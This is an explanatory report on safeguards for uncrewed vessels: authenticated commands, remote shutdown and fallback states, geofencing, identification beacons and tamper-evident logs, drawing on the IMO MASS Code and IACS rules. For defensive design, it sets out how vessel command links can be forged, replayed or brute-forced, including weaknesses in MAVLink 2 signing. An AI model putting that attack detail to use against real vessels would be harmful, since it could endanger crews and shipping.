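# Safety-by-design standards for high-risk maritime AI: authenticated command, remote shutdown, geofencing, identification beacons and tamper-evident logs

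## What are the five safeguards, and which vessels are they for?

An uncrewed vessel is a boat, ship or underwater vehicle that operates with nobody on board. People may steer it from a distance, or software on board may steer while people watch, and some vessels switch between the two during a voyage. Engineers can build five safeguards into such a vessel before it goes to sea. Authenticated command proves that an order is genuine. Remote shutdown lets someone elsewhere end the mission safely. A geofence enforces limits on where the vessel may go, an identification beacon tells others what it is, and a tamper-evident log makes any later change to the records detectable.

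On an ordinary ship, the crew does all of this without a specification. An officer who gets a strange order over the radio can question it, pull back the throttle, check the chart, answer a hail and give evidence afterwards. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, acknowledges in the preamble to its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* that international shipping rules assumed that ships would have such a crew. The MASS Code, which is non-mandatory, took effect on 1 July 2026 and covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, whether or not anyone is on board. A binding version is due to enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

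### The vessels

The busiest commercial market is in small craft. Reiner (2026), in *Autonomy Offshore*, reports that more than 300 suppliers offer 825 designs and prototypes, covering surface vessels, larger autonomous ships, underwater vehicles and gliders, though this count gives little idea of how many are at sea. Surface survey boats map the seabed, inspect pipelines and cables, and monitor wind farms, mostly by following planned lines and collecting data that engineers can compare with the last survey. One centre ashore may supervise several boats. Haagensen (2026), an executive at the survey company Ocean Infinity, writes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* that the company's coastal surveillance vessels in the Middle East can work simultaneously under a single control centre, whose operators monitor them and step in when required.

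Autonomous underwater vehicles do similar work below the surface without a tether. In 2018 Ocean Infinity ran up to six of them from one support ship off Australia and, by Reiner's account, surveyed nearly 6,800 kilometres of seabed lines in 19.8 days. The five safeguards are hard to apply to these vehicles because radio hardly penetrates seawater. A submerged vehicle gets no satellite position, cannot broadcast its identity by radio and usually has only a slow acoustic link. Sound takes about two seconds to travel three kilometres through water. A shutdown order sent by radio cannot reach the vehicle until it surfaces.

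Cargo ships with nobody aboard are much rarer. Von Ah (2025) told Congress in *Coast Guard*, testimony for the US Government Accountability Office, that autonomous ships were not widely used, although local Coast Guard commanders had received 48 requests involving the technology since 2024. Shipowners tend to move people off the bridge in stages. The Chinese container ship Zhi Fei can switch between crewed, remote and uncrewed operation. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a study for a very large ore carrier whose bridge would be empty only in low-risk conditions such as open-ocean passage.

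*Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare*, a 2025 study by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), identified 60 programmes in 17 countries to develop naval craft for surveillance, anti-submarine warfare and attack. Almost half of the systems it reviewed can be armed with light weapons, mines, torpedoes or missiles. The MASS Code does not apply to warships, which leaves the choice of safeguards largely to each navy.

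A vessel is "high-risk" in the ordinary sense if its failure could kill people or do serious damage. That depends more on weight, speed, cargo and nearby traffic than on how advanced the software is. European Union law also uses "high-risk" for a legal category of AI systems that are subject to specific duties. Canada's 2022 policy on small uncrewed craft reflects the ordinary sense. Transport Canada lets an owner skip the formal risk assessment if the craft is no longer than 2 metres and no heavier than 100 kilograms, stays within the operator's sight, runs only in daylight and good visibility, and keeps away from shipping lanes, harbours and bathing beaches.

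### The path of an order

UNIDIR's *Uncrewed Maritime Systems Primer* (2023) defines an uncrewed maritime system as the vehicle together with the control system that operates it, and an order has to pass through both. Suppose a fishing boat has strayed onto a survey line, and the operator wants the survey boat to turn to a heading of 090 degrees (due east) and slow to four knots.

The order starts in the remote operations centre, usually ashore, where the operator looks at camera, radar and chart displays and enters the new heading. An operator with four boats on the screen may turn the wrong one, or may act on a picture that is several seconds old. An attacker can also get in here, with a stolen password or malicious software on the workstation. iTrust (2023), a cyber security research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, notes in its guidelines for autonomous ships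 that the shore centre makes monitoring possible but also gives hackers a path into the ship.

The order travels from the centre over a mobile network if the boat is near the coast, or by satellite farther out. Rain, a gap in coverage or a failed antenna can interrupt the link. Someone with a transmitter can jam it, listen in, or try to insert their own orders. Delay also matters, because a boat doing 20 knots covers about 50 metres in five seconds. *MASS balancing innovation safety security* describes the arrangements for Reach Remote 1, an uncrewed vessel that Kongsberg Maritime designed. All traffic between centre and vessel runs over an enclosed network with end-to-end encryption and strict access rights. Ville Vihervaara of Kongsberg says the firewalls that keep intruders out must not slow the link too much, so the company has tested the delay at its operations centres.

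On board, a controller receives the order and works out how far to turn the rudder and how fast to run the engine. It also uses the navigation system, which combines radar, cameras and satellite positioning into one picture of the surroundings. A programming mistake or a drifting sensor can corrupt that picture by accident, and an attacker can corrupt it deliberately with false signals. According to iTrust, remotely controlled ships of the kind it studied also cannot detect when their automation is faltering and hand control back, so people ashore have to notice. Under the IMO's MASS Code, however, an autonomous or remotely operated system should now be able to detect whether it is still working within the conditions for which its designers approved it.

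The rudder and the engine come last. On a crewed ship, somebody would go and look if a hydraulic leak left the rudder stuck at ten degrees or a drifting rope fouled the propeller.

The vessel then reports its new heading and position to the centre, a step that is easy to overlook. If the reported position is false, the operator's next order will be wrong even though it is genuine. Faults spread this way because each part of the system relies on data from the others, which iTrust describes as a cascade through the ship's connected systems.

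### The five safeguards

Authenticated command protects a vessel against forged orders. Each order carries proof of who sent it, that nobody has altered it, and that it is not a recording of an earlier order. The controller checks this proof before it moves the rudder. Authenticated command does not protect against a careless operator or an intruder who has taken over the operator's workstation, because orders sent from there carry valid proof.

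Remote shutdown is for a vessel that is doing something dangerous while its communications link still works, perhaps because its software has misinterpreted its surroundings or because the operator can see a hazard that the sensors have missed. The command ends the mission and brings the vessel to a safe condition. Stopping the engine is one way to do that, but often a poor one, because a boat without power drifts with the wind and current onto whatever is in its path.

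A geofence is a boundary stored in the vessel's own memory that the control system prevents the vessel from crossing. It guards against a wrong route, whether an operator typed it, a program computed it or an intruder sent it, and it still works when the communications link is down. But it needs the vessel's correct position. If that position is false, the vessel can cross the real boundary while its computer places it inside.

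An identification beacon signals a vessel's identity and position to others, and may also mark it as uncrewed. Without this signal, a skipper who meets a low grey boat with no one on deck has no reason to suspect that it may not answer a hail, and a harbour master who finds one adrift may not know whom to call.

A tamper-evident log makes alterations to its records detectable, though it cannot prevent them. This matters after a collision because there is no helmsman to interview, and the owner or the software supplier often holds the best evidence and may have a reason to alter it.

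### Hashes, codes and signatures

Three pieces of cryptography recur in these safeguards. The first is the hash, a number of fixed length that a computer calculates from data of any length using a fixed public procedure. With SHA-256, a widely used procedure, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match is strong evidence that the data are unchanged. But anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder who alters an order can attach a new hash that matches it.

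A shared-key authentication code closes that gap by mixing a secret number into the calculation. In a simplified example, the centre and the vessel both hold the secret key 7, and the rule is to multiply the heading by the key, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. For heading 090 the code is 48, because 630 leaves 48 when divided by 97. If an intruder changes the heading to 190 but leaves the code alone, the vessel calculates 69 and rejects the order. This simple rule would not be secure in practice, because anyone who overheard a single order with its code could work out the key. Real schemes such as HMAC use hashes to prevent that. However, because both ends hold the same key, a thief who extracts it from a captured boat can forge orders to every boat that shares it, and the code cannot settle a dispute over which end produced a message.

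A digital signature uses two keys. The sender signs with a private key and keeps it secret, while everyone else can have the public key, which only checks signatures. In a miniature version of the RSA scheme, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and both sides keep remainders after division by 33. To sign a message whose hash is 4, the centre raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and uses the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, the vessel raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096 and leaves a remainder of 4, matching the hash. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the private key. If a vessel holds only the public key, someone who captures it can't use that key to sign commands.

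A valid code or signature does not show that an order is new. An intruder who records a genuine "stop" order on Monday can reuse it on Friday unless the order also contains a counter or a time that the vessel checks.

### Position, identity and operating limits

GNSS is the collective name for satellite positioning systems such as GPS and Galileo. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time. The receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and converts the delay into a distance. It needs four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. Radio signals travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so tiny timing errors cause large position errors. The signals are very faint by the time they reach the sea, so a modest transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or broadcast imitations that the receiver accepts as real (spoofing).

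Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio to other ships and shore stations. The position normally comes from the ship's GNSS receiver, so spoofing the receiver also falsifies the broadcast. AIS messages also carry no proof of origin. A successor, the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES), adds authentication. The IMO expects rules allowing VDES as an alternative to AIS to enter into force on 1 January 2028.

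A vessel's operational envelope describes its capabilities and limitations. The IMO wants it to cover the area of operation, radio coverage, traffic, weather and the division of tasks between people and machines. A fallback state is the predefined condition that the vessel enters when it can no longer stay inside that envelope. For example, a survey boat might be approved to work in one bay, in waves of up to 1.5 metres and within mobile coverage. If one of its two radars fails and it can still work safely, it is in a degraded state but remains inside its envelope. If the waves reach two metres, it has left the envelope and must enter a fallback state, such as holding its bow to the sea at low speed. Under the code, a boat that is outside its envelope and not in a fallback state is in an unsafe state.

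One fallback may not be enough, because holding position requires a working engine and anchoring requires a seabed within reach of the chain. Where the assessed risks warrant it, the IMO wants a vessel to have at least two independent fallbacks ready throughout normal operation. A geofence enforces only the geographic part of the envelope.

In *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, Fjortoft and Rødseth (2020) trace the idea of an envelope for ships to the "operational design domain" in SAE J3016, a standard for automated road vehicles. They use the envelope to describe how human operators and automation share the work. The MASS Code keeps both terms, applying the envelope to the whole ship and the design domain to each system on board.

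### Where the list comes from

The five safeguards come from several sources, one of which is the policing of aerial drones. Tan (2023), in *The Threat Posed by Unmanned Surface Vessels*, a commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, argued that governments could adapt measures they already used against rogue drones. He proposed registration and remote identification, mandatory at least for craft above a certain size or capacity, along with exclusion zones around ports, sea lanes and dams and a ban on night operation. He was concerned with malicious owners, above all smugglers and attackers with explosives. Such owners can ignore an exclusion zone that exists only in law, which limits what his proposals can achieve. A geofence is an attempt to build the zone into the vessel's own controls.

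The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) recommends overlapping measures for military diplomacy, to keep the United States and China from misreading each other's uncrewed platforms. They include standard signals for these platforms, possible exclusion zones for armed ones and mechanisms to indicate that an operator has lost control.

Authentication and tamper-evidence come from a different source, the classification societies, which set technical rules for ships and certify that ships meet them. In *Why AI in maritime safety requires class discipline* (Cyprus Shipping News, 2026), Anil Kumar Korupoju, a surveyor at the Indian Register of Shipping, called for authenticated interfaces and tamper-evident event data as foundations for any AI that influences safety at sea. He had in mind ships with officers on the bridge who use AI as an aid. He did not extend the two measures to uncrewed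 vessels, but doing so is reasonable and arguably more pressing, because no officer is on board to question the AI's output.

Neither Tan nor Korupoju asks for remote shutdown. The closest provisions in the general principles of the IMO's MASS Code are the fallback states and the requirement that crew and remote operators be able to intervene and override the system.

Some regulators had required some of these safeguards earlier. Since 2022, Transport Canada has required small uncrewed craft above the 2-metre class to have a distinct AIS signal, a declared area of operation, records of system health and navigation events, and a qualified person at the control centre throughout. Its policy does not require authenticated commands or a boundary that the vessel itself enforces.

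A limited search found no document that proposes all five safeguards together. The most likely place to find one is the Society of Maritime Industries' *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* (2024). This voluntary code is aimed mainly at craft under 24 metres and has separate chapters on cyber security, on situational awareness and control, and on identification and record-keeping.

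## How can a vessel know that an order is genuine?

The controller on an uncrewed vessel can check an order only by the data that arrive over the link, so the sender has to include proof of origin in them.

### What the scheme has to withstand

An intruder without the key may try to forge, alter or replay the survey boat's order to turn to 090 degrees and slow to four knots. A subtler attack is to block the real order and release it half a minute later, when the fishing boat has moved and the turn leads straight towards it. A well-made scheme should defeat all four attacks.

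A stolen key is harder to deal with, because a thief's orders pass the same cryptographic checks as the owner's. The designer can only limit what each key may do and how long it remains valid. An intruder at a captured workstation can also send orders with valid proof. To guard against this, the owner can require a second person to approve the few orders that could do great damage, and can set limits on board that no order can lift.

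### One order, field by field

A complete order for the survey boat could look like this.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel | Survey boat 3 | Prevents an order for one boat from working on another |
| Sender | Centre A, navigation console 2 | Identifies the key and the permissions that apply |
| Sequence number | 4,182 | Exposes a repeated order |
| Time of issue | 14:05:10 UTC | Gives the order's age |
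| Expiry | 14:05:20 UTC | Limits the harm from delay |
| Instruction | Heading 090, speed 4 knots | States what the boat should do |
| Signature | A number calculated from every field above | Exposes any change and proves who holds the key |

The boat first confirms that the order has the right format and carries the boat's name. It looks up the stated sender's public key and checks the signature. It then compares the sequence number with the last one it accepted, 4,181, and the expiry time with its own clock. The boat must check the signature before it updates its count, because otherwise a single forged message numbered nine million would make it refuse every genuine order that followed.

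These checks authenticate the order by confirming that it came from console 2, that nobody has changed it, and that it is fresh. The boat must also check authorisation, meaning whether console 2 may steer it at that moment. For example, a sonar technician ashore may hold a valid key for switching the sonar on and off. If the boat accepted a rudder order authenticated with that key, the wrong person would be steering even though the cryptography had worked. So the boat also needs a table of what each sender may do and a record of which centre has control. Finally, it checks the order against its own condition and limits, carries it out, and returns a signed receipt with the same sequence number. If it refuses the order, it sends a signed reply saying so, which lets the centre tell a refused order from a lost one.

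Ten seconds is a sensible validity period for a helm order, since a boat at 20 knots covers about 100 metres in that time. An order to meet a support ship on Friday has to stay valid much longer. Checking whether an order has expired requires a clock, unlike checking its sequence number. If the boat sets its clock from GNSS alone, someone who spoofs the signal can influence which orders it accepts.

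Many systems authenticate the connection instead of each order. The two ends prove their identities once, then send everything through an encrypted tunnel. The tunnel protects orders well, but only between its two ends, so a compromised gateway between the satellite modem and the rudder controller can insert its own orders. A signature on each order stays with it until it reaches the controller, which can then check that the order is genuine. A vessel with a satellite link can use both methods.

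### A worked case: MAVLink 2

MAVLink is an open messaging protocol that small uncrewed vehicles, including boats, use to exchange orders and data with a control station. Its second version can add 13 bytes to each message to authenticate it. According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, eight bits identify the link, 48 bits give the time in units of 10 microseconds since the start of 2015, and the last 48 bits are the signature. This signature is actually a shared-key authentication code. To produce it, the sender joins a 32-byte secret key to the message, link number and timestamp, hashes the result with SHA-256, and keeps the first 48 bits of the hash.

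Someone without the key has to guess the signature. There are 2^48 possibilities, about 281 trillion, so trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 8,900 years, and finding the right one would take half that on average. If a fast network connection allowed a million tries a second, trying them all would take only about nine years, so the controller should limit the rate of attempts or raise an alarm after repeated failures.

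An attacker cannot feasibly guess a random 32-byte key, but MAVLink also lets an operator type in a phrase, which the software hashes to make the key. An attacker who has recorded one signed message can then test phrases on their own computer, where no rate limit applies. There are about 209 billion possible phrases of eight lower-case letters, and a machine that tries a billion a second can test them all in three and a half minutes.

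The timestamp also serves as a sequence number. A receiver discards a message if its timestamp is earlier than that of the previous message in the same stream, or more than one minute behind the receiver's own clock. This prevents an ordinary replay. A delayed order can still be accepted up to a minute late if nothing newer has arrived in that stream, and a boat at 20 knots travels about 600 metres in that time. The signing block has no expiry field, so a designer who wants a ten-second limit on helm orders has to add one.

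The receiver also has to store the time so that it survives a loss of power. MAVLink's developers recommend saving it at least once a minute. *MAVLink Message Signing*, from the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, acknowledges that most vehicles are shut down by pulling out the battery, so the saved time usually dates from the day the key was set. If such a vehicle has no clock, a message recorded since that day could pass the test after a restart, until the vehicle gets the correct time from GNSS or a correctly signed message. A small battery-backed clock largely solves this problem.

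A bigger weakness is that signing is optional. MAVLink lets each system decide when to accept unsigned messages. The PX4 autopilot has signing off by default. Even if the owner switches it on, PX4 accepts every message until a key is installed, so anyone in range can command the boat. PX4 also always accepts unsigned radio-status reports, aircraft-traffic reports and collision warnings, because they may come from equipment that cannot sign. This lets a stranger forge a collision warning.

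The shared key is also a problem because anyone who holds it can claim any sender number. The boat therefore cannot distinguish the sonar technician from the navigator or enforce different permissions for them. PX4 stores the key on a memory card. Anyone who obtains the card can read the key, and removing the card turns signing off. That may be tolerable for a small drone that lands beside its owner, but less so for a survey boat that spends days unattended.

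MAVLink signing is probably good enough to protect a light craft close to shore against forged orders if each boat has its own random key and no mode accepts unsigned messages, but it is too weak for a vessel that could kill people.

### Keys for a vessel that is away for weeks

The owner can install the first keys by cable before the vessel sails. With digital signatures, the vessel needs only a root public key at first, and the owner keeps the matching private key offline ashore. The owner signs a short certificate for each console with the private key. A certificate might state that a certain public key belongs to console 2, that the console may steer boats 1 to 4, and that the certificate expires at noon on Tuesday. The vessel checks the certificate with the root key, then checks the order with the key in the certificate.

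When an operator's laptop disappears, the centre wants to revoke the key on it so that every vessel rejects it. A boat that has been out of contact for three weeks cannot have received that message, and a thief may reach it first. Short-lived certificates solve most of the problem. The centre is always online and can renew its certificates every day, so a stolen key stops working within a day even if the boat hasn't heard of the theft. The boat must never let its clock go back past the last time it recorded, or it could accept an expired certificate. If the service that issues certificates is down for more than a day, nobody can steer, so an owner might choose certificates that last three days and accept that a stolen key would work for longer.

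Routine key rotation can lock the owner out. If a boat deletes its old key as soon as a new one arrives, and the centre has made a mistake with the new one, the owner can no longer command the boat. It is safer for the boat to keep both keys until it has accepted an order under the new one. A second root key, stored elsewhere, provides a backup if the first is lost.

Shared keys are harder to replace from a distance because the operator has to send the new secret itself. PX4's developers have documented two approaches. In one, the autopilot accepts a new key only over a USB cable, so somebody has to visit the boat. In the other, which suits a distant boat better, it accepts a key over any link, but a change must be signed with the current key and cannot be made while the vehicle is armed, meaning ready to move. However, the first person to connect to a boat without a key can set one, and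 because MAVLink does not encrypt its messages, anyone listening can read a new key sent over an unencrypted radio link.

All these arrangements are harder to use with underwater vehicles, because acoustic links can be very slow. On a link that carries 100 bits a second, MAVLink's 13 bytes of authentication data take about a second to send, and an ordinary 64-byte digital signature takes about five. A designer can shorten the message by loading a numbered list of permitted orders (surface, hold depth, return to the ship) before launch, so that the instruction fits into one byte. With a four-byte counter and a four-byte authentication code, the whole order is nine bytes long and takes less than a second to send.

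A 32-bit code is hard to guess over an acoustic link because an attacker has to use the same slow channel. At one try a second, trying all 4.3 billion codes would take 136 years. The code needs a key shared between sender and vehicle, so each vehicle should have its own. A submerged vehicle cannot correct its clock by GNSS, so protection against replayed orders has to rely mostly on the counter. The counter does not detect a delayed order. To detect one, the vehicle can send a random number and accept only an order that includes it and arrives within a set time. This exchange adds about four seconds of sound travel at a range of three kilometres.

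### Handing over control

Two control centres with valid keys can do as much damage as one intruder if they steer the same vessel in different directions. Under 18.2.5 of the IMO's MASS Code, in the chapter on remote operations, control should be possible from only one place at a time, the current control location should be clear both ashore and on board, and control should not be lost during a transfer. Transfer should also remain possible when a centre fails.

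The code does not prescribe a method, but a control number works. Suppose the number is 7 and Centre A is steering. Centre B sends a signed request, and A signs a release that names B. The boat checks both, raises the number to 8 and informs both centres. From then on it refuses any order marked 7, including one from A that was delayed in a satellite queue. A stays in control until both messages have arrived, so there is no gap in control. If the boat's reply gets lost, the centres may disagree for a while about who is steering, but either can request the onboard record, which settles it.

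If Centre A loses power and nobody there can sign the release, Centre B needs a way to take over alone, which a thief with B's key could also use. A reasonable compromise is to also require a signature from someone outside both centres. Choosing who holds this outside key is much the same problem as choosing who holds the keys to a shutdown order.

Authentication can conflict with the need for a fast override. Section 16.5 of the code calls for a means of overriding the navigation system that is simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. An operator who has to find a security token and type in a passcode during an emergency loses several seconds. Operators should therefore log in at the start of the watch, so that the override itself takes one action.

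### What the IMO and the classification societies require

The MASS Code covers authentication only briefly. Under paragraph 17.2.10, connectivity should ensure that transmitted data keep their integrity and come from "authorized authenticated sources". The paragraph sets no key length and does not mention replay, expiry or revocation. A footnote refers to the unified requirements of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) for detail. Two of these deal with cyber resilience: UR E26 for the whole ship and UR E27 for individual systems. They apply to nearly all ships contracted for construction since 1 July 2024, according to *IACS UR E26 and E27 guidance* (Tierney, 2024).

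The 2023 revision of IACS's *UR E26* (2022) treats any network outside its scope as untrusted, including public satellite and mobile links. Traffic over such a network needs a secure connection that authenticates both ends, encrypts the data and protects them from alteration. Remote users need at least two kinds of proof of identity, such as a password and a token. IACS's *UR E27* (2022) adds that a system must let its owner change every default credential at installation and refresh all credentials later. On wireless links it must authenticate people, programs and devices, and people should have only the permissions their duties require. The standard for cryptography is "commonly accepted security industry practices", which has the advantage of staying current as those practices change.

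These requirements assume a crew. Under IACS's rule, nobody may gain remote access until a responsible person on board has explicitly accepted it, and surveyors test for this before delivery. An uncrewed vessel has nobody on board to accept, so it fails the test. IACS allows a substitute if it counters the same threats equally well, adds no greater risk and is not already required by the rules. An on-board program that opens a remote session only after two people ashore have signed for it might qualify. The IMO's footnote does not address this conflict, so each classification society will have to decide what it accepts.

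The requirements are also modest. UR E27's basic list groups its measures under headings such as protection against "casual or coincidental" access and manipulation, a low bar for a vessel that a determined attacker may want to steer. Under a note in UR E26, systems need not identify every human user uniquely, so if four operators share one account, nobody can establish afterwards which of them ordered a turn. Because the surveyors' tests concern connections and logins, a ship could pass them all and still carry out a replayed order that entered behind the tunnel.

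### Cryptography that the owner can replace

A ship that enters service in 2027 may still be working in 2050, and some of today's signature schemes will probably not last that long. On 5 December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are meant to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. Both companies have brought forward their own switch to these standards to the first half of 2027.

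A shipowner cannot tell from this whether the weaknesses affect the keys on a particular vessel. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to list their public-key algorithms and speed up the switch. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read its wording as a warning about 256-bit elliptic curves, which many digital signatures use. Hurst (2026) is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, because the agency's older guidance already favoured larger keys. The public text does not show which reading is right, but a designer choosing a scheme now has little reason to rely on those curves alone.

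Post-quantum signature schemes may themselves need replacing. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens one such scheme, HAWK, though it affected no production system. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) assesses a separate quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-DSA, NIST's post-quantum signature standard, and its companion ML-KEM. Against the present standards, this attack takes vastly more computation than older attacks that were already far out of reach, but the group expects the attack to improve. It recommends continuing the switch to post-quantum schemes, using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that operators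 can replace a scheme quickly.

For vessels, the hardest part of that advice is replacing cryptography quickly. In its advisory, the NSA stressed that being able to replace cryptography matters as much as its strength (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The agency also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). One example is an engine controller whose start-up chip accepts new software under only one kind of signature, because the owner has to replace the chip if that signature scheme fails.

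So the order format should include a number that identifies the signature scheme, and leave room for a longer signature. The vessel should be able to hold keys for two schemes at once, and its start-up chip should require signatures under two unrelated schemes before it accepts new software. After a switch, the vessel must reject the old scheme, or an attacker will use it. MAVLink's 13 bytes have a fixed layout with no field for the scheme, so changing schemes requires new software at both ends. However, its shared-key code uses a hash, whereas the NSA's inventory concerns public-key algorithms.

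Post-quantum signatures are also long. An ML-DSA signature at the highest security level is 4,627 bytes long, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. A satellite link at 100,000 bits per second can send it in under half a second. The acoustic link, at 100 bits per second, would need more than six minutes, which is a strong reason to keep using shared-key codes under water.

### A genuine order can still be wrong

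In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Jeans reported the collision for Reuters that August and also described an accident in a separate Navy test a few weeks before it. A support boat was towing a drone boat that suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

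The report contains no evidence of an intruder. Its explanation comes from one anonymous source with direct knowledge, who attributed both accidents to a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and the two builders declined to comment. If the source is right, signatures would not have helped, because a mistaken throttle order from an authorised program still carries a valid signature.

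Checking the order against the boat's condition might have helped. If the crew has marked a boat as under tow, its controller can reject any throttle order until someone on the scene clears the mark. The autonomy software should also be treated as a separate sender, with its own key, permissions and sequence numbers, so that the controller can detect when messages from it are lost. Jeans does not report which messages went wrong, so it is unclear whether either measure would have prevented these accidents.

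### A specification and its tests

The following specification would suit a survey boat that works within radio or satellite coverage. The time limits are illustrative, and a faster or heavier vessel would need tighter ones. Testers should use the real controller and real links, record every refusal, and repeat the tests after each software update that affects the command path. A boat that fails any row even once does not meet the specification.

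| Requirement | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| The boat refuses forged orders | Send 100,000 orders with random signatures, with one genuine order among them | The boat carries out only the genuine order, before it expires, and raises an alarm |
| The signature covers every field | Change each field of a valid order in turn | The boat refuses every altered order |
| The boat refuses replayed orders | Resend a recorded order at once, after a sudden power cut, and with false GNSS time | The boat refuses it each time |
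| Helm orders expire after 10 seconds | Hold back a genuine order for 11 seconds | The boat refuses it and reports why |
| Permissions limit each key | Send a rudder order under the sonar technician's key | The boat refuses it, though the signature is valid |
| No unsigned mode exists at sea | Start the boat with its key store empty or removed | The boat will not leave the berth under remote control |
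| Stolen keys die without contact | Keep the boat offline for six weeks, then use a console key stolen on the first day, with the revocation notice blocked | The boat refuses the order |
| One place commands | Have two centres send orders during a handover, and cut the link at each step | The boat never accepts steering orders from both, and always accepts them from one when the link is up |
| The owner can replace the scheme | Switch to a second signature scheme while the boat is afloat, then send an order under the old one | The switch needs no new hardware, and the boat refuses the old scheme |
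| Valid orders must fit the boat's condition | Mark the boat as under tow and send a signed throttle order | The engine does not respond, and the operator sees the reason |

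## What should a vessel do when it is told to stop or loses contact?

Once the survey boat has verified that an order to stop is genuine, the right response depends on where it is, which equipment still works and why somebody wants it to stop. The same is true when the boat loses its link to the centre, except that nobody ashore can then help choose the response.

### Why cutting the engine may be unsafe

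If the operator cuts the engine one nautical mile upwind of a shoal, and wind and current carry the boat toward it at 1.5 knots, the boat reaches the shoal in 40 minutes. If the nearest tow is 90 minutes away, the boat would need at least 2.25 nautical miles of clear water downwind. The likely drift speed and the time until help could arrive both change during a voyage, so the software on board should keep multiplying the two and comparing the result with the chart.

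A boat without thrust also steers badly, because its rudder needs water flowing past it, and tends to turn side-on to the waves. A loaded cargo ship may travel a kilometre or more after its engine stops.

Automatic stops can do the same harm. On 26 March 2024, the Dali, a conventional crewed container ship, lost electrical power as it left Baltimore and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Six people died, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard releases report on Ports and Waterways Safety Act* (2026). The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the blackout stopped the main engine's cooling pump and the steering pumps. It also listed as a safety concern that the engine was set to shut down at low cooling-water pressure, although this did not cause the blackout. Shutting down to protect the engine is usually sensible, but not when the ship is minutes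 from a bridge. For each automatic shutdown on an uncrewed vessel, the designer should decide in advance when to sacrifice the engine to save the vessel.

A stopped vessel is also an obstacle. In a US Navy test in July 2025, a drone boat stalled and was adrift when a second boat ran over it, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) describes a similar risk on roads: when a remotely driven car loses its connection and brakes suddenly, a driver close behind cannot anticipate it and may run into the car. A ship following another up a narrow channel has the same problem and takes much longer to stop than a car.

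### Five orders that people call "shutdown"

People use the word "shutdown" for at least five different orders, and a vessel needs a separate message for each.

| Order | Effect | Example of use | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop propulsion | The propeller stops and the boat drifts | A swimmer is close to the propeller | Someone confirms that the water is clear |
| End the mission | The boat abandons its task and enters a fallback state | The software has mistaken a buoy for a boat | An operator approves a new plan |
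| Hand over control | Another person or centre steers | The operator falls ill | The new controller hands it back |
| Cut off a centre | The boat ignores all orders from that centre | An intruder has taken over the workstations | Someone outside the centre confirms that it is secure |
| Disable for good | The boat can no longer move or accept orders | Thieves have captured it | It does not end without a rebuild |

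If an operator sends a "stop" command without saying what kind of stop is meant, it is usually safest for the vessel to end its mission and keep its engine available. Permanently disabling a vessel rarely makes anyone at sea safer, because it leaves the vessel adrift.

The IMO's MASS Code has no order called remote shutdown. It defines an override as taking over control of a function, which is closest to the handover in the table. Paragraph 12.4.3 does mention "shutting down", but it refers to the communications and control of a compromised operations centre. The owner should be able to detect the breach early and have a separate mechanism for isolating the centre. The vessel should then enter a fallback state, or accept control from another place if one is available. It may resume contact with the centre only after someone has validated the centre's security. The mechanism has to be separate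 because an intruder who controls the workstations can block any cut-off order that passes through them. A thief could also use the same order to lock out the rightful owner, so choosing who may send it needs as much care as designing the mechanism.

### Choosing a fallback state

Under section 8.4 of the code, a vessel should notify its operators when it enters a fallback state. The designer has to define in advance how the vessel enters the state, stays in it safely and recovers from it, in a form that surveyors can test. The fallback response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment. Paragraph 9.6.2 also uses "fallback state" for a system that continues at reduced performance, which is called a degraded state elsewhere in the code.

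The record attached to a ship's safety certificate has a table for the fallback states, with their entry conditions, responses and any order of priority. The IMO leaves the owner to fill it in. The survey boat's table could look like this.

| Condition | Response | Exit |
|---|---|---|
| Contact is patchy, but everything on board works | Slow to four knots | Contact stays steady for a minute, or the lost-contact timer runs out |
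| Contact is lost, but everything on board works | Leave any channel and hold position | An operator releases the boat, or 30 minutes pass |
| Contact is still missing after 30 minutes | Go to a refuge by a route that the master approved before departure | The boat arrives and anchors |
| The engine or steering has failed, the water is less than 15 metres deep, and the chart shows no cable or pipeline | Anchor | Someone inspects the boat and releases it |
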